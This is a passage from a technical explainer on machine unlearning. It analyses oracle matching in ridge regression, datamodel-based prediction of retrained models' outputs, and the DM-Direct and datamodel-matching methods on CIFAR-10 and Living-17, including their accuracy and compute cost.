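Here X holds one training input per row, y holds the labels, and the positive constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights (the regularisation). Georgiev and colleagues take d to be larger than the number of examples, because large networks also have more weights than training examples. Without the penalty, infinitely many choices of θ would then typically fit the labels perfectly. The penalty makes the minimum unique, so training always gives the same result and the distribution of oracles reduces to a single vector θ*, the minimiser for the retained inputs X_R and their labels.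 Let θ₀ be the original model and X_F the forgotten inputs.

Every ridge solution is a weighted sum of its training inputs, since a component orthogonal to all of them would add to the penalty without changing any prediction on them. The difference θ₀ − θ* is therefore also a weighted sum of training inputs. Setting the gradient to zero for both models and subtracting gives it exactly:

θ₀ − θ* = (X_RᵀX_R + λI)⁻¹ X_Fᵀ r,

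where r lists the original model's errors on the forget set (label minus prediction). The inverse divides each component by λ plus a number that measures how much the retained inputs vary in that direction. In directions orthogonal to all the retained inputs, that number is zero and the formula divides by λ alone. When λ is small, nearly all the change that retraining makes is in these orthogonal directions.

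### The error after t steps

The ridge loss on the retain set is quadratic with its minimum at θ*, so it equals a constant plus (θ − θ*)ᵀ(X_RᵀX_R + λI)(θ − θ*). One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore multiplies the error θ − θ* by I − 2η(X_RᵀX_R + λI). Oracle matching minimises ‖Xθ − Xθ*‖² over all the training inputs, and each of its steps multiplies the error by I − 2ηXᵀX. Starting from θ₀, the errors after t steps are

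descent: θ_t − θ* = (I − 2ηλI − 2ηX_RᵀX_R)^t (θ₀ − θ*)

matching: θ_t − θ* = (I − 2ηXᵀX)^t (θ₀ − θ*).

This is Theorem 1 of *Attribute-to-Delete*, slightly rearranged. Both errors shrink exponentially if η is small enough. But in a direction orthogonal to the retained inputs, X_RᵀX_R contributes nothing, so only the penalty moves the weights, and descent multiplies the error by 1 − 2ηλ per step. A larger η would shrink this error faster, but descent diverges if η is too large for the directions in which the retained inputs vary most.

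Matching moves the weights in these directions without a penalty term, because X includes the forgotten inputs, which have components in those directions. Matching could not correct a component of the error orthogonal to every training input, but θ₀ − θ* has none.

### The simulation

Georgiev and colleagues tested how much this matters on 100 inputs, each made up of 400 random, normally distributed numbers. They generated the labels with a random linear model plus noise of variance 4, and chose five random examples as the forget set. They first set λ to 4, the value that gives the best predictions on average for this amount of noise.

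About 24% of the forgotten inputs' squared length lay in the span of the retained inputs (the set of all their weighted sums), as expected for random inputs, since the span has 95 of the 400 dimensions. But less than 0.01% of the squared length of θ₀ − θ* lay in the span, because the formula for that difference divides by 4 in directions orthogonal to the span and typically by several hundred within it.

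Matching converged much faster than descent, and a rough calculation shows by how much. For random inputs like these, the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction, lie between about 100 and 900. With the best step size for that range, matching removes at least 20% of the remaining error per step in each of these directions, so about 1% is left after 20 steps. Descent at its largest stable step size removes only about 0.9% per step in the orthogonal directions, so it needs about 500 steps to reduce the error to 1%.

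With λ = 400, full-batch descent was slightly faster than matching. By the same calculation, the penalty alone can remove nearly half of the orthogonal error per step at this λ. But this λ is a hundred times the value that predicts best, so descent was faster only with far too much regularisation. A second simulation, with inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, gave the same pattern.

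The researchers also tried matching on the retained examples alone, which barely reduced the error. This method cannot move the weights in directions orthogonal to the retained inputs, where almost all the error lies. The advantage of matching therefore comes mainly from including the forgotten inputs.

Matching on the forgotten examples alone also has an exact answer. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed this method for linear models in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, well before datamodel matching. They proved that it moves the weights by the projection of θ* − θ₀ onto the span of the forgotten inputs, which brings them as close to θ* as any combination of those inputs can. In the simulation above, that projection would remove about three quarters of the squared error, leaving the model at about half its original distance from the oracle. The rest of the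 error remains because moving the weights along a forgotten input also changes the predictions on retained examples, and those changes can't be corrected without including retained examples in the matching.

### Ascent in a regression model

Combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set made quick progress at first and then diverged, at both values of λ. The first steps help because ascent pushes the weights in much the same direction as the oracle's targets would. But in the orthogonal directions, the retain loss has a curvature of only λ, while the ascent term has a negative curvature of about 300 times its weight in the objective. With λ = 4, the objective has no minimum if the ascent weight is above roughly 0.01.

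Unlearning can also fail when the objective has a minimum. *Ascent Fails to Forget* analyses a simplified logistic regression with a ridge penalty and an exponential loss, in which all the examples that affect a given weight w push it the same way. The solution satisfies w·e^w = s/λ, where s is the share of training examples that affect the weight. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and that 90 of 900 retained examples and 5 of 100 forgotten ones affect the weight. The share is 9.5% in the full data and 10% in the retain set, so retraining raises the weight from 1.71 to 1.75. Descent with ascent subtracts the forget set's share from the retain set's, which leaves 5% and lowers the weight to 1.33. Every step towards that solution moves the weight further from its retrained value, so early stopping cannot help.

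### Small batches and gradient disagreement

The calculations for matching and descent so far use every example at each step. In practice, training uses small random batches, and Georgiev and colleagues found that matching beat descent in this setting at both values of λ. Their Theorem 2 bounds the expected squared error for small-batch training, relative to its starting value, for any fixed step size η below a certain limit. After t steps of matching, this relative error is at most a constant times (1 − γη)^t, where γ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX divided by the number of examples. After t steps of descent, it is at least a constant times 1/t².

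The reason is *gradient disagreement*, which is the average squared length of the individual examples' loss gradients once training has reached θ*. In matching, example i has the loss (x_iᵀθ − x_iᵀθ*)², with gradient 2(x_iᵀθ − x_iᵀθ*)x_i. This gradient is zero at θ* for every example, so a training step on any batch leaves θ at θ*.

In ridge descent, each example's gradient has one term that pulls the prediction towards the label and another, from the penalty, that pulls the weights towards zero. At θ*, these terms cancel when summed over the whole retain set, but they can't cancel for every example separately unless all the inputs lie along one line. A step on a random batch therefore moves the weights away from θ* even after they have reached it. With a fixed step size η and gradient disagreement σ², the expected squared error never drops below η²σ²/2.

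Shrinking η lowers this floor but also slows the approach. With a budget of t steps, η must be at least of order 1/t for the weights to make meaningful progress, and substituting 1/t for η in the floor gives the bound of 1/t². This bound understates descent's error because the proof counts only the noise from the last step. Including the noise from earlier steps makes the floor proportional to η and raises the best possible error to order 1/t. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) gives an upper bound for such problems that agrees with this rate up to a logarithmic factor. At this rate, cutting the squared error tenfold takes descent about ten times as many steps, whereas matching needs only a fixed number of extra steps.

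Strong regularisation gave full-batch descent an advantage that disappears with small batches. With λ = 400 and batches of five, the best step size for descent was about 100 times smaller than with λ = 4. Each step shrinks all the weights, including those that fit retained examples outside the current batch. Larger steps reduced the error faster in the orthogonal directions but increased it within the span of the retained inputs.

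The result for matching has an older counterpart in numerical analysis. The Kaczmarz method solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly adjusting the current solution to satisfy one equation exactly. Matching on one example at a time does the same if each step is just large enough to hit that example's target. Strohmer and Vershynin proved in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence* that choosing the equations at random gives exponential convergence when they have a common solution. Kang and Zhou (2022) extended the analysis in *Error estimates of Kaczmarz and randomized Kaczmarz methods* to systems with many solutions, such as one with more weights than examples. They showed that the part of the starting point orthogonal to all the equations never changes, which is not a problem here because θ₀ and θ* have no such part.

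### When the targets are wrong

Both theorems assume that the targets are the true outputs of the oracle, the retrained model. This is realistic for ridge regression, where Izzo and colleagues compute the oracle's predictions on deleted examples exactly, without retraining. For a single forgotten example, the oracle's error is the original model's error divided by 1 − h, where h depends only on the training inputs and the regularization strength λ. Neural networks have no such formula, so their targets must be estimated.

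Suppose the targets are Xθ* + e, where e lists the error in each one. If no training input is a weighted sum of the others, which is typical when dimensions outnumber examples, some choice of weights fits even the wrong targets perfectly. Write X⁺ for the pseudoinverse of X, the matrix that turns e into the shortest vector v with Xv = e. The targets are then exactly the outputs of a model with weights θ* + X⁺e. The derivation of Theorem 1 still holds with this vector in place of θ*, so matching converges exponentially to

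θ* + X⁺e.

The length of the error X⁺e is at most the length of e divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of X (the square root of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX). In a direction where the training inputs hardly vary, a large change in the weights changes the predictions only slightly, so fitting a small error in the targets can require a large change in the weights. Kang and Zhou quote the same bound for the random one-at-a-time method. *Randomized Kaczmarz solver for noisy linear systems* (2009) proves that the method progresses as fast with errors in the equations as without them, until the errors stop its progress at a threshold that depends on the matrix.

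Two very similar examples show the effect. Let the retained input be (1, 0.1, 0) with label 1, the forgotten input be (1, −0.1, 0) with label 0, and λ be 0.02. Solving the ridge equations gives the original weights (0.495, 2.5, 0) and the oracle's weights (0.971, 0.097, 0), which are 2.45 apart. The original model has a large weight on the second coordinate because only this coordinate separates the two labels. On the forgotten input, the original model predicts 0.245 and the oracle predicts 0.961. The formula of Izzo and colleagues gives the same target, since h is 0.745 and 0.245 / (1 − 0.745) is 0.961.

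The singular values of X are 1.41 and 0.141. If both targets are 0.1 too high, matching converges to (1.071, 0.097, 0), which is 0.1 from the oracle. If the retained example's target is 0.1 too high and the forgotten one's is 0.1 too low, it converges to (0.971, 1.097, 0), which is 1.0 from the oracle. The target errors are the same size in both cases, but the resulting error in the weights is ten times larger in the second. With opposite errors of more than 0.245, the model would end up further from the oracle than it started.

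This damage is hard to detect from the training examples. The predictions on the two inputs are off by only 0.1 each, and the matching loss falls to zero. On a new input such as (0, 1, 0), the prediction is off by 1.0.

If the signs of the opposite errors are reversed, the second weight moves from 2.5 to −0.903. With η = 0.25, it passes the oracle's value of 0.097 after about 122 steps and continues until it is 1.0 too low. So even with fixed targets, the model can overshoot the oracle if a target lies beyond the oracle's output. Numerical analysts use the term semi-convergence for error that falls at first and then rises as the method fits the noise. Stopping early would help here, but without the oracle's weights there is no way to know when to stop.

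### Where deep networks differ

The penalty in the regression model gives plain descent an advantage it lacks in deep networks, by guaranteeing a unique solution and moving the weights towards it. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, analyse linear regression without a penalty, where training picks the smallest weights that fit all the labels. The original model already fits the retain set perfectly, so fine-tuning on that set leaves the weights unchanged. They found nearly the same result in a network trained on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning to forget one class, the network scored 8% on a measure of forgetting on which a retrained network scored 100%.

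Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove a broader version. If the original model fits every training example perfectly, it minimises the loss on each, so the loss gradients on the forget set are zero as well and an update built from them can only add noise. The oracle can also no longer be defined as "a model that minimises the loss on the retain set", since the original model meets that description. They define it instead as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest weights. Under that definition, the matching formula in Theorem 1 still holds, because it does not contain λ and the smallest-weight solutions are also weighted sums of training inputs. Matching would therefore converge even though gradient descent cannot change the model.

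Only part of Theorem 2 carries over to neural networks. If the oracle has the same architecture as the network being trained, the oracle's weights reproduce its outputs on every example, so matching has no gradient disagreement at those weights. But descent converges slowly in the theorem because of the ridge penalty. Garrigos and Gower note that networks with many more weights than examples can often fit all their training data, and then ordinary training has no gradient disagreement either.

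The convergence of the weights does not carry over to deep networks. In regression, the predictions on the training inputs determine the oracle's weights, because the weights of both models lie in the span of those inputs. A network can produce the same outputs with many different weights, and an oracle trained from a different random start may have weights far from the original model's. A network's internal features also change during fine-tuning, unlike the fixed inputs of a linear model, so a linear calculation describes the network at best for small changes.

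The theorems also don't explain why a sample of about 4% of the retain set was enough for the image classifiers. In the simulation, training on a fixed sample of 4 of the 95 retained inputs, together with the forgotten ones, would remove about 77% of the squared error, hardly more than using the forgotten inputs alone. Much of the difference is probably because photographs of the same class resemble one another far more than random vectors do.

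## Predicting the oracle's outputs with datamodels

For neural networks, the targets can come from *predictive data attribution*, which means estimating how a model's outputs would change if a developer changed its training set. Let f_x(A(S′)) be the output on an input x of a model that the procedure A trains on S′, some subset of the full training set S. A *datamodel* for x is a function that takes S′ and returns an approximation of that output. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the idea in February 2022 and gave the function a very simple form:

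predicted output on x = β₀ + (sum of β_i over all examples i in S′).

Each training example has one weight, β_i, which measures how much its presence raises the output on x. The datamodel uses only the list of which examples are present, not their contents. Training runs on the same subset give different outputs, and the datamodel predicts their average, so it describes a training recipe rather than a particular model.

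### Estimating the weights

The weights come from a regression in which each observation is a whole trained network. Georgiev and colleagues drew 20,000 random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a ResNet-9 on each. For a given input x, the j-th observation consists of the j-th network's output on x and a row of 50,000 zeros and ones, with a one for each training image in the j-th half. The fitted weights minimise

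(1/m) · Σ_j (predicted output for half j − actual output of network j)² + λ · Σ_i |β_i|,

where m is the number of networks and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, infinitely many choices of the 50,000 weights would typically fit the 20,000 observations perfectly. The penalty, known as the lasso, sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem if a prediction depends on only a few training images, and *STRIDE* (2026) reports that influence was concentrated in this way on several datasets. The penalty matters even when data are plentiful. Ilyas and colleagues found that a regression on 300,000 networks without it predicted worse than one on 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ.

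Every input uses the same networks, so a new input needs only a new regression. Georgiev and colleagues fit one regression for each combination of input and class, because fine-tuning needs a target for every logit. All the CIFAR-10 training images would require half a million regressions, but a fine-tuning sample of 100 forget images and 2,000 retained images requires only 21,000.

Ilyas and colleagues predicted a single number per image, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. They first considered predicting whether the network classifies the image correctly, but for more than 30% of the test images, either all their networks were right or all were wrong, which left no variation for a regression to explain. The margin also had a roughly bell-shaped distribution across runs, which suits least squares, while the probability of the correct class and the loss did not.

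When x was a training image, Ilyas and colleagues left out every network that had trained on x, so x had no weight in its own datamodel. Unlearning requires this weight, because the current model has trained on the forgotten image and the oracle has not, so the prediction must include the image's effect on itself. Georgiev and colleagues therefore include this *self-weight* in their datamodels, where it is usually the largest weight.

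### The subtraction rule

The oracle's training set is S without the forget set F. A linear datamodel therefore predicts the oracle's output as

(β₀ + sum of β_i over S) − (sum of β_i over F).

The first bracket is the datamodel's prediction for a model trained on all the data. Such a model already exists, so its actual output can replace the prediction. If θ₀ is the existing model and h(x) the target, this gives

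h(x) = f_x(θ₀) − (sum of β_i(x) over F).

In words, the target is the current output minus the summed weights of the forget examples.

For example, suppose the forget set contains three images, and one of them has a margin of 6.0 under the current model. That image's own weight is 2.1, and the other two have weights of 0.7 and −0.2. The negative weight might belong to a similar-looking image from another class, whose removal makes the correct answer easier. The weights sum to 2.6, so the target margin is 6.0 − 2.6 = 3.4. The model's confidence in the correct class should therefore fall from 99.8% to 96.8%. The actual method does the same subtraction separately for each of the ten logits.

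The substitution removes the constant β₀ and the weights of the retained examples from the calculation, so errors in them don't affect the prediction. Without the substitution, the prediction would require adding up nearly 50,000 weights for a training set twice as large as any used to fit the regression.

It also gives each model its own target. If a developer unlearns the same images from a hundred models, each model's target is its current output shifted by the same amount, so the targets vary as much as the original outputs did. This avoids the clustering that would result from fine-tuning every model towards a single oracle. However, a constant shift doesn't change the spread, so if retraining makes the margin on some image more variable, the targets will have the right average but vary too little.

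### Why a linear form works

Training a network involves hundreds of steps on a complicated loss surface, so there is no obvious reason why the result should be a sum of separate contributions from the training examples. Ilyas and colleagues tested this assumption by drawing new random halves of CIFAR-10, training 100 networks on each, and comparing the average margins with the datamodels' predictions. The correlation was above 0.99. That figure pools many images, so it partly reflects differences in margin between images, but the relationship also held for individual images.

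The second test is closer to unlearning. The researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images from the full training set, choosing them for their relation to a particular test image, for instance because they had the largest weights. They then retrained 20 times and measured the change in the test image's margin. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs. When they removed as many as 10,240 images, a fifth of the data, the correlation remained strong, though with more scatter. Removing images with zero weight had a negligible effect, as predicted. The researchers made these comparisons only on test images, so they did not test self-weights. A correlation of 0.96 could also occur if all the predictions were too large by the same factor.

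Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they had "very little justification" for the linear form and left the reason as an open question. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, October 2022) gave a partial answer. Any function of a training subset can be written as a constant plus terms for single examples, pairs, triples and so on. The best linear datamodel captures the constant and the single-example terms, and its mean squared error equals the combined size of the remaining terms.

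To bound that error, Saunshi and colleagues compare the outputs f and f′ of networks trained on two random subsets with a correlation of ρ between them. A term for a group of k examples contributes to the average of f·f′ in proportion to ρ^k, so terms for larger groups contribute much less. If the outputs nevertheless agree closely, those terms must be small. Let H be the average of f·f′ divided by the average of f². The share of the average of f² that a linear datamodel misses is then at most

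(1 − H) / (1 − ρ²).

For about 44% of 1,000 test examples, H was above 0.9, which at a small ρ limits the missed share to about a tenth.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the average of f² includes the constant. If an image's margin averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the average of f² is 101, and the constant contributes 100 of that. The missed share would be below 1% even if none of the variation were linear. Saunshi and colleagues found a much worse fit for examples near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero, and scaling the error this way probably explains part of the difference. Unlearning depends on how the output changes, so Ilyas and colleagues' removal experiments are better evidence for the subtraction rule than the bound is.

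The theory is more helpful in explaining why effects add up better in margins than in probabilities. Take an image with a margin of 8 that depends on four training images, each of which adds 2. Removing one lowers the margin to 6 and the probability of the correct class by only 0.2 percentage points. Four such effects add up to about 0.9 points, but removing all four images lowers the margin to zero and the probability by 50 points. The effects on the margin add up exactly, while those on the probability don't, because a probability close to 1 changes little until most of the images supporting it are removed. Saunshi and colleagues prove that in cases like this the effect of a group on the probability can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

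### When examples can replace one another

Even when measured in margins, the effects of training images do not add up if the images can substitute for each other. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) argues that examples rarely contribute independently, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that additive scores can give near-duplicates too much weight.

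If the training data contains two near-copies of an image, the margin on some other image might be 6.0 with both present, 5.8 with one and 3.0 with neither. When a random half of the data includes one copy, it also includes the other about half the time. A copy adds 0.2 to the margin when the other is present and 2.8 when it is absent, so the regression gives each copy a weight of about 1.5. If the forget set contains both copies, the target is 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0, which is correct. If it contains only one, the target is 6.0 − 1.5 = 4.5, but the oracle's margin is 5.8.

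Larger groups can cause the opposite error. Suppose there are ten near-copies, and any one of them is enough for the full margin. A copy then makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, which happens in one of 512 random halves. The ten weights sum to about 0.06, although removing all ten copies would lower the margin by 3. Such absences are more common in smaller subsets. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that datamodels from smaller subsets are better at detecting the effects of large groups, while those from larger subsets are better for an unusual image that depends on a few others. But with subsets of 10% of the training set, the ten weights would sum to about 11.6, nearly four times too much. A subset size of about 23% would be right for this group but wrong for the pair.

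Real photographs are seldom such perfect substitutes, and the removal experiments suggest that errors this large are uncommon on CIFAR-10. They are most likely when the forget set consists of similar images or includes only part of a group.

### Self-weights, cross-weights and a scale of 0.9

If self-weights are so large, they might be enough by themselves to predict the outputs. In the worked example, subtracting only the image's self-weight of 2.1 from 6.0 gives 3.9, close to the full prediction of 3.4. Georgiev and colleagues compared predictions with and without *cross-weights* (the effects of images on other images) on a random forget set and a set of related images. Leaving out the cross-weights made no difference on the random set but made predictions worse on the related set, particularly for the images with the largest errors.

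As a rough example, suppose an image has a self-weight of 2.1 and 99 close relatives in the training data, each with a cross-weight of 0.03. If the forget set consists of the image and all its relatives, the cross-weights sum to 2.97, more than the self-weight, and the target falls from 3.9 to 0.93. A random forget set of 100 images that includes this one would contain 0.2 of its relatives on average, which would shift the target by 0.006.

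Multiplying the self-weights by a constant did not make up for the missing cross-weights. No constant could do so on retained or validation images, because these images are not in the forget set and self-weights alone therefore predict no change in their outputs. In fact, removing a cluster of related images changes the outputs on similar images throughout the data.

Scaling all the weights down by the same factor helped slightly. The best factor was about 0.9, which in the worked example reduces the subtraction from 2.6 to 2.34 and raises the target to 3.66. Similar values worked best for both kinds of forget set, so a developer could choose the factor in advance using one forget set for which real oracles exist.

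Georgiev and colleagues do not explain why the weights are too large. A likely reason is that the regression measures each image's effect in networks trained on half the data, where fewer similar images can take its place. The near-copy with a weight of 1.5 and an actual effect of 0.2 is an extreme case of this. The lasso cannot be the cause, since it pulls weights towards zero.

### The linear datamodeling score

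The usual measure of a datamodel's accuracy is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TRAK*. To compute it for one input, an evaluator draws new random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. The evaluator then predicts each model's output by adding up the datamodel's weights for the examples in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many inputs. It is 1 if the datamodel puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than random. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate the LDS.

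Because the score uses only ranks, it does not detect errors of scale. Doubling every weight leaves the LDS unchanged but moves the target in the worked example from 3.4 to 0.8. The factor of 0.9 also has no effect on the LDS. Another limitation, noted in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), is that the LDS evaluates sums of individual scores, so a non-linear datamodel scores no higher for capturing the joint effects of a group.

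Georgiev and colleagues estimated datamodels from 1,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 networks, then measured the LDS and used KLoM to measure the quality of the predicted outputs. The LDS rose over the whole range, but KLoM, averaged over the forget sets, began to level off. They hypothesize that the two measures test different predictions, since the LDS uses random subsets like those in the regression, while unlearning removes a small and often non-random group from the full data.

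The number of weights in each prediction supports this. For simplicity, suppose the weight of an image is the average output of the networks trained on it minus the average output of the rest. If outputs have a standard deviation of σ across m networks, the error in one weight has a standard deviation of 2σ/√m. Comparing random halves involves all 50,000 weights, and their errors combine to σ·√(50,000/m). That is about 7σ with 1,000 networks and 1.1σ with 40,000, so more networks could improve the ranking a lot. The target for a forget set of 100 images involves only 100 weights, and its error is 0.63σ with 1,000 networks, 0.2σ with 10,000 and 0.1σ with 40,000. The lasso lowers all these figures by removing most of the weights, but predictions for small forget sets still need far fewer networks.

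KLoM also compares distributions, so once the error in a target is much smaller than the ordinary variation between oracles, reducing it further hardly changes the histograms. Training more networks of the same kind does not remove the remaining errors, which come from substitution between images and from using half the data. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that estimates that are less accurate but take much less compute may work almost as well for unlearning.

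### DM-Direct

The subtraction rule can itself serve as an unlearning method. A developer can keep the original model, compute its output on each input, subtract the forget weights, and return the result. Georgiev and colleagues call this *DM-Direct*. It involves no fine-tuning, so it shows how accurate the predictions are before fine-tuning adds any errors.

One plot shows the margins of individual forget and retained images, for a group of 100 related CIFAR-10 images, under the original models, the oracles and DM-Direct. DM-Direct's corrected margins closely followed those of the oracles in every case shown. KLoM scores on both image datasets were also close to those of full retraining for almost all images.

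Across the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, DM-Direct was 89.9% to 90.0% accurate, while the retrained models it is meant to match were 88.3% to 88.5% accurate. If their outputs matched, their accuracy would be the same. The researchers do not comment on the difference. Subtracting the effects of as few as ten images could hardly add 1.5 percentage points, so it more likely comes from the starting models or from how the researchers measured accuracy.

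One of the three reasons Georgiev and colleagues give for still wanting a model with new weights is speed, since every new input needs its own datamodel. For CIFAR-10, the developer would have to run 20,000 networks on the input and fit ten regressions before returning an answer. The developer would also have to store all those networks, whereas datamodels for a fixed set of images need only the recorded outputs.

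Another reason is that people may want to share the model or fine-tune it for other tasks. DM-Direct corrects the outputs of one model on one task, and the correction does not carry over to models built from its weights.

The remaining reason is privacy. DM-Direct keeps the original model, which was trained on the forget set, and a deletion request may require destroying that model. Using DM-Direct on new inputs makes this worse, because about half of the 20,000 stored networks were also trained on any given forgotten image.

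## Datamodel matching: results and cost

DM-Direct corrects a model's outputs without changing its weights. *Datamodel matching* (DMM) changes the weights by fine-tuning the model to match the same corrected outputs. It is oracle matching with datamodel predictions in place of the true oracle outputs.

1. Draw r images at random from the retain set and add the whole forget set.
2. For each of these images, take the original model's logits and subtract the summed datamodel weights of the forget images, one class at a time. The results are the targets.
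3. Fine-tune the original model in small batches to reduce the squared difference between its logits and the targets. Stop after T passes over the combined set.

The targets stay fixed because they depend on the original model's outputs, not on those of the model being trained. Oracle matching draws new retained images before every pass, but in Georgiev and colleagues' pseudocode, DMM draws them only once, which limits the number of regressions.

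### Settings

Georgiev and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with batches of 512 images. Plain stochastic gradient descent worked about as well. They tried retain samples 5, 20, 100 and 400 times the size of the forget set, 1 to 8 passes, and four learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. After an initial search, they varied only the sample size and the number of passes, as with oracle matching.

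With 100 forget images and a sample of retain images 20 times as large, each pass has five batches, so eight passes update the weights 40 times. The original training on CIFAR-10 updated them about 2,350 times. Larger forget sets need more computation. With 500 forget images, the same settings take 84,000 image presentations, or 7% of a full retraining. Larger samples do too. The largest sample for 100 forget images covers four fifths of the retain set, and eight passes over it take 27% of a full retraining. For ten forget images, a sample 20 times as large is only 0.4% of the retain set. Oracle matching needed about 4%, so a forget set of ten would need a sample about 200 times its size.

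The researchers tried more settings for the existing methods than for DMM. For SCRUB, they tested 48 or 360 combinations on every forget set, depending on the version of the paper, compared with at most 16 per forget set for DMM. They then reported each method's best scores for a given amount of compute. *Ascent Fails to Forget* warns that choosing the best of many runs after seeing the scores can make even gradient ascent look successful. With ten random images to forget, some ascent runs came close to the oracles, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which a developer without oracles could not have known. In this comparison, choosing the best runs favours the existing methods, so it can't explain DMM's lead over them.

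### Closeness to the oracles

The main comparison uses two forget sets, one of 100 related images from CIFAR-10 and one of 500 random images from Living-17, and further plots cover the other ten. On both datasets, Georgiev and colleagues found that DMM came close to full retraining and did nearly as well as oracle matching with true outputs. It beat all the existing unlearning methods and came much closer to the oracles than a network retrained from scratch for as long as the fine-tuning took.

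These results appear in plots, without exact scores. The closest available figures are for DM-Direct, whose KLoM score averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.8 over the forget sets, on a scale that ends near 12. DMM fine-tunes a model toward the same outputs, which adds some error, so its average is probably a little higher. In a DMM run, most individual images that reached the oracles' range stayed there, as they had with true targets.

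The existing methods again often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. The unchanged model is a strong baseline because the overall score averages the forget, retain and validation sets, and this model already behaves much like an oracle on the last two. Gradient ascent and SCRUB can lose more on those two sets than they gain on the forget set.

On some datasets, leaving the original model unchanged nearly matches retraining, even on the forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* compared original models with oracles on MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset with many near-duplicates. When the forget set was a tenth of the training data, the 95th percentile of KLoM was 1.79 on the forgotten digits and 1.71 on validation digits. Almost any cautious method would therefore appear to succeed on MNIST. CIFAR-10 is a better test because the original models and the oracles clearly differ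 on the forgotten images.

### Tail errors and accuracy

DMM makes its largest errors on a few per cent of retained and validation images, the same drift that occurs with true targets. In the conference version, Georgiev and colleagues used Living-17 to test their explanation that fine-tuning undoes some of the original overfitting. They had trained all their models without data augmentation (random crops and flips that vary each image between passes), following earlier work on unlearning. With augmentation, the models overfit much less, and the 95th percentile of KLoM on the retain set after oracle matching fell from 2.88 to 0.62. They had not retuned the method for the new models.

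This is good evidence for the overfitting explanation. It also suggests that the drift would be smaller in practice, since augmentation is routine in image classification. However, the test used true oracle outputs, so it does not show that datamodels predict the outputs of models trained with augmentation equally well.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The table gives the lowest and highest validation accuracy across the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets. For each method and forget set, the researchers used the settings with the lowest 99th percentile of KLoM on that set.

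| Method | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 88.25% | 88.53% |
| DMM | 89.46% | 89.93% |
| Further training on the retain set | 88.44% | 88.49% |
| SCRUB | 81.62% | 88.36% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.92% | 88.48% |

DMM avoids the loss of accuracy that SCRUB and gradient ascent cause on some forget sets. Its models are 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the retrained ones, though Georgiev and colleagues describe the two as matching.

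Fine-tuning does not cause the accuracy surplus, because DM-Direct has a similar surplus without it, and DMM is 0.1 to 0.5 points less accurate than DM-Direct. The starting models may be responsible. Further training on the retain set changes a model very little, and that baseline's accuracy was 88.4% to 88.5%, so its starting models were probably about that accurate. If DMM started from slightly better models, that would explain the gap, but the comparison with the oracles would then include a difference unrelated to unlearning.

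A low KLoM score does not rule out such a gap. The 95th percentile leaves out the worst 5% of images, and a change in the predicted class on 1.5% of all images is enough to produce the largest difference in the table. Small margin shifts on images near the decision boundary could also produce a gap like this.

### Tests by other researchers

*Ascent Fails to Forget* repeated part of the comparison on the same nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, testing gradient ascent, ascent combined with descent, and SCRUB, with 100 models for each choice of settings. As in the earlier work, most ascent runs either stayed near the original model or damaged it badly. On one group of related images, some runs that combined ascent with descent improved results on the forget set without breaking the model, but they used about 25% of the compute of a full retraining to unlearn 0.2% of the data. No run made progress on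 the most influential images. SCRUB stayed close to the original model, whereas in the DMM paper its best settings for the forget set reduced accuracy to about 82% on two of the nine sets.

These results support the claim that the existing methods do badly, but the experiments do not include DMM. The results are also not fully independent, since the code builds on the public benchmark by Rinberg and colleagues, and Rinberg is one of DMM's inventors. That benchmark supplies oracles for these forget sets, so other researchers could use it to compare DMM with a newer method. They would have to run DMM themselves, because the benchmark paper contains no DMM scores and the plots in the DMM paper are too coarse for exact comparison. A search for such work needs to cover two titles, because ICLR 2025 listed the DMM paper as *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*.

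### The cost of the datamodels

The compute figures for DMM include only the fine-tuning. The main results also depend on 20,000 networks, each trained on half of the data. A pass over half the data takes half as long, so training these networks takes about as much compute as 10,000 full trainings. Georgiev and colleagues report that 1,000 networks are enough for effective unlearning, which would reduce the compute to about 500 full trainings. The experiment they cite varied the number of networks only for DM-Direct, but DMM uses the same predictions, so the conclusion probably applies to DMM too.

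Let C be the cost of estimating the datamodels and f the cost of fine-tuning for one request, both as multiples of a full retraining. After N requests, DMM has cost C + fN and retraining each time would have cost N. The two are equal when

N = C / (1 − f).

The paper's figure of less than 5% is for oracle matching, but DMM uses the same fine-tuning step, so 0.05 is a reasonable value for f. With that value, DMM breaks even after about 526 requests with 1,000 networks and about 10,526 with 20,000. Even if fine-tuning took no compute, the first number would fall only to 500, because nearly all the compute goes into the predictions.

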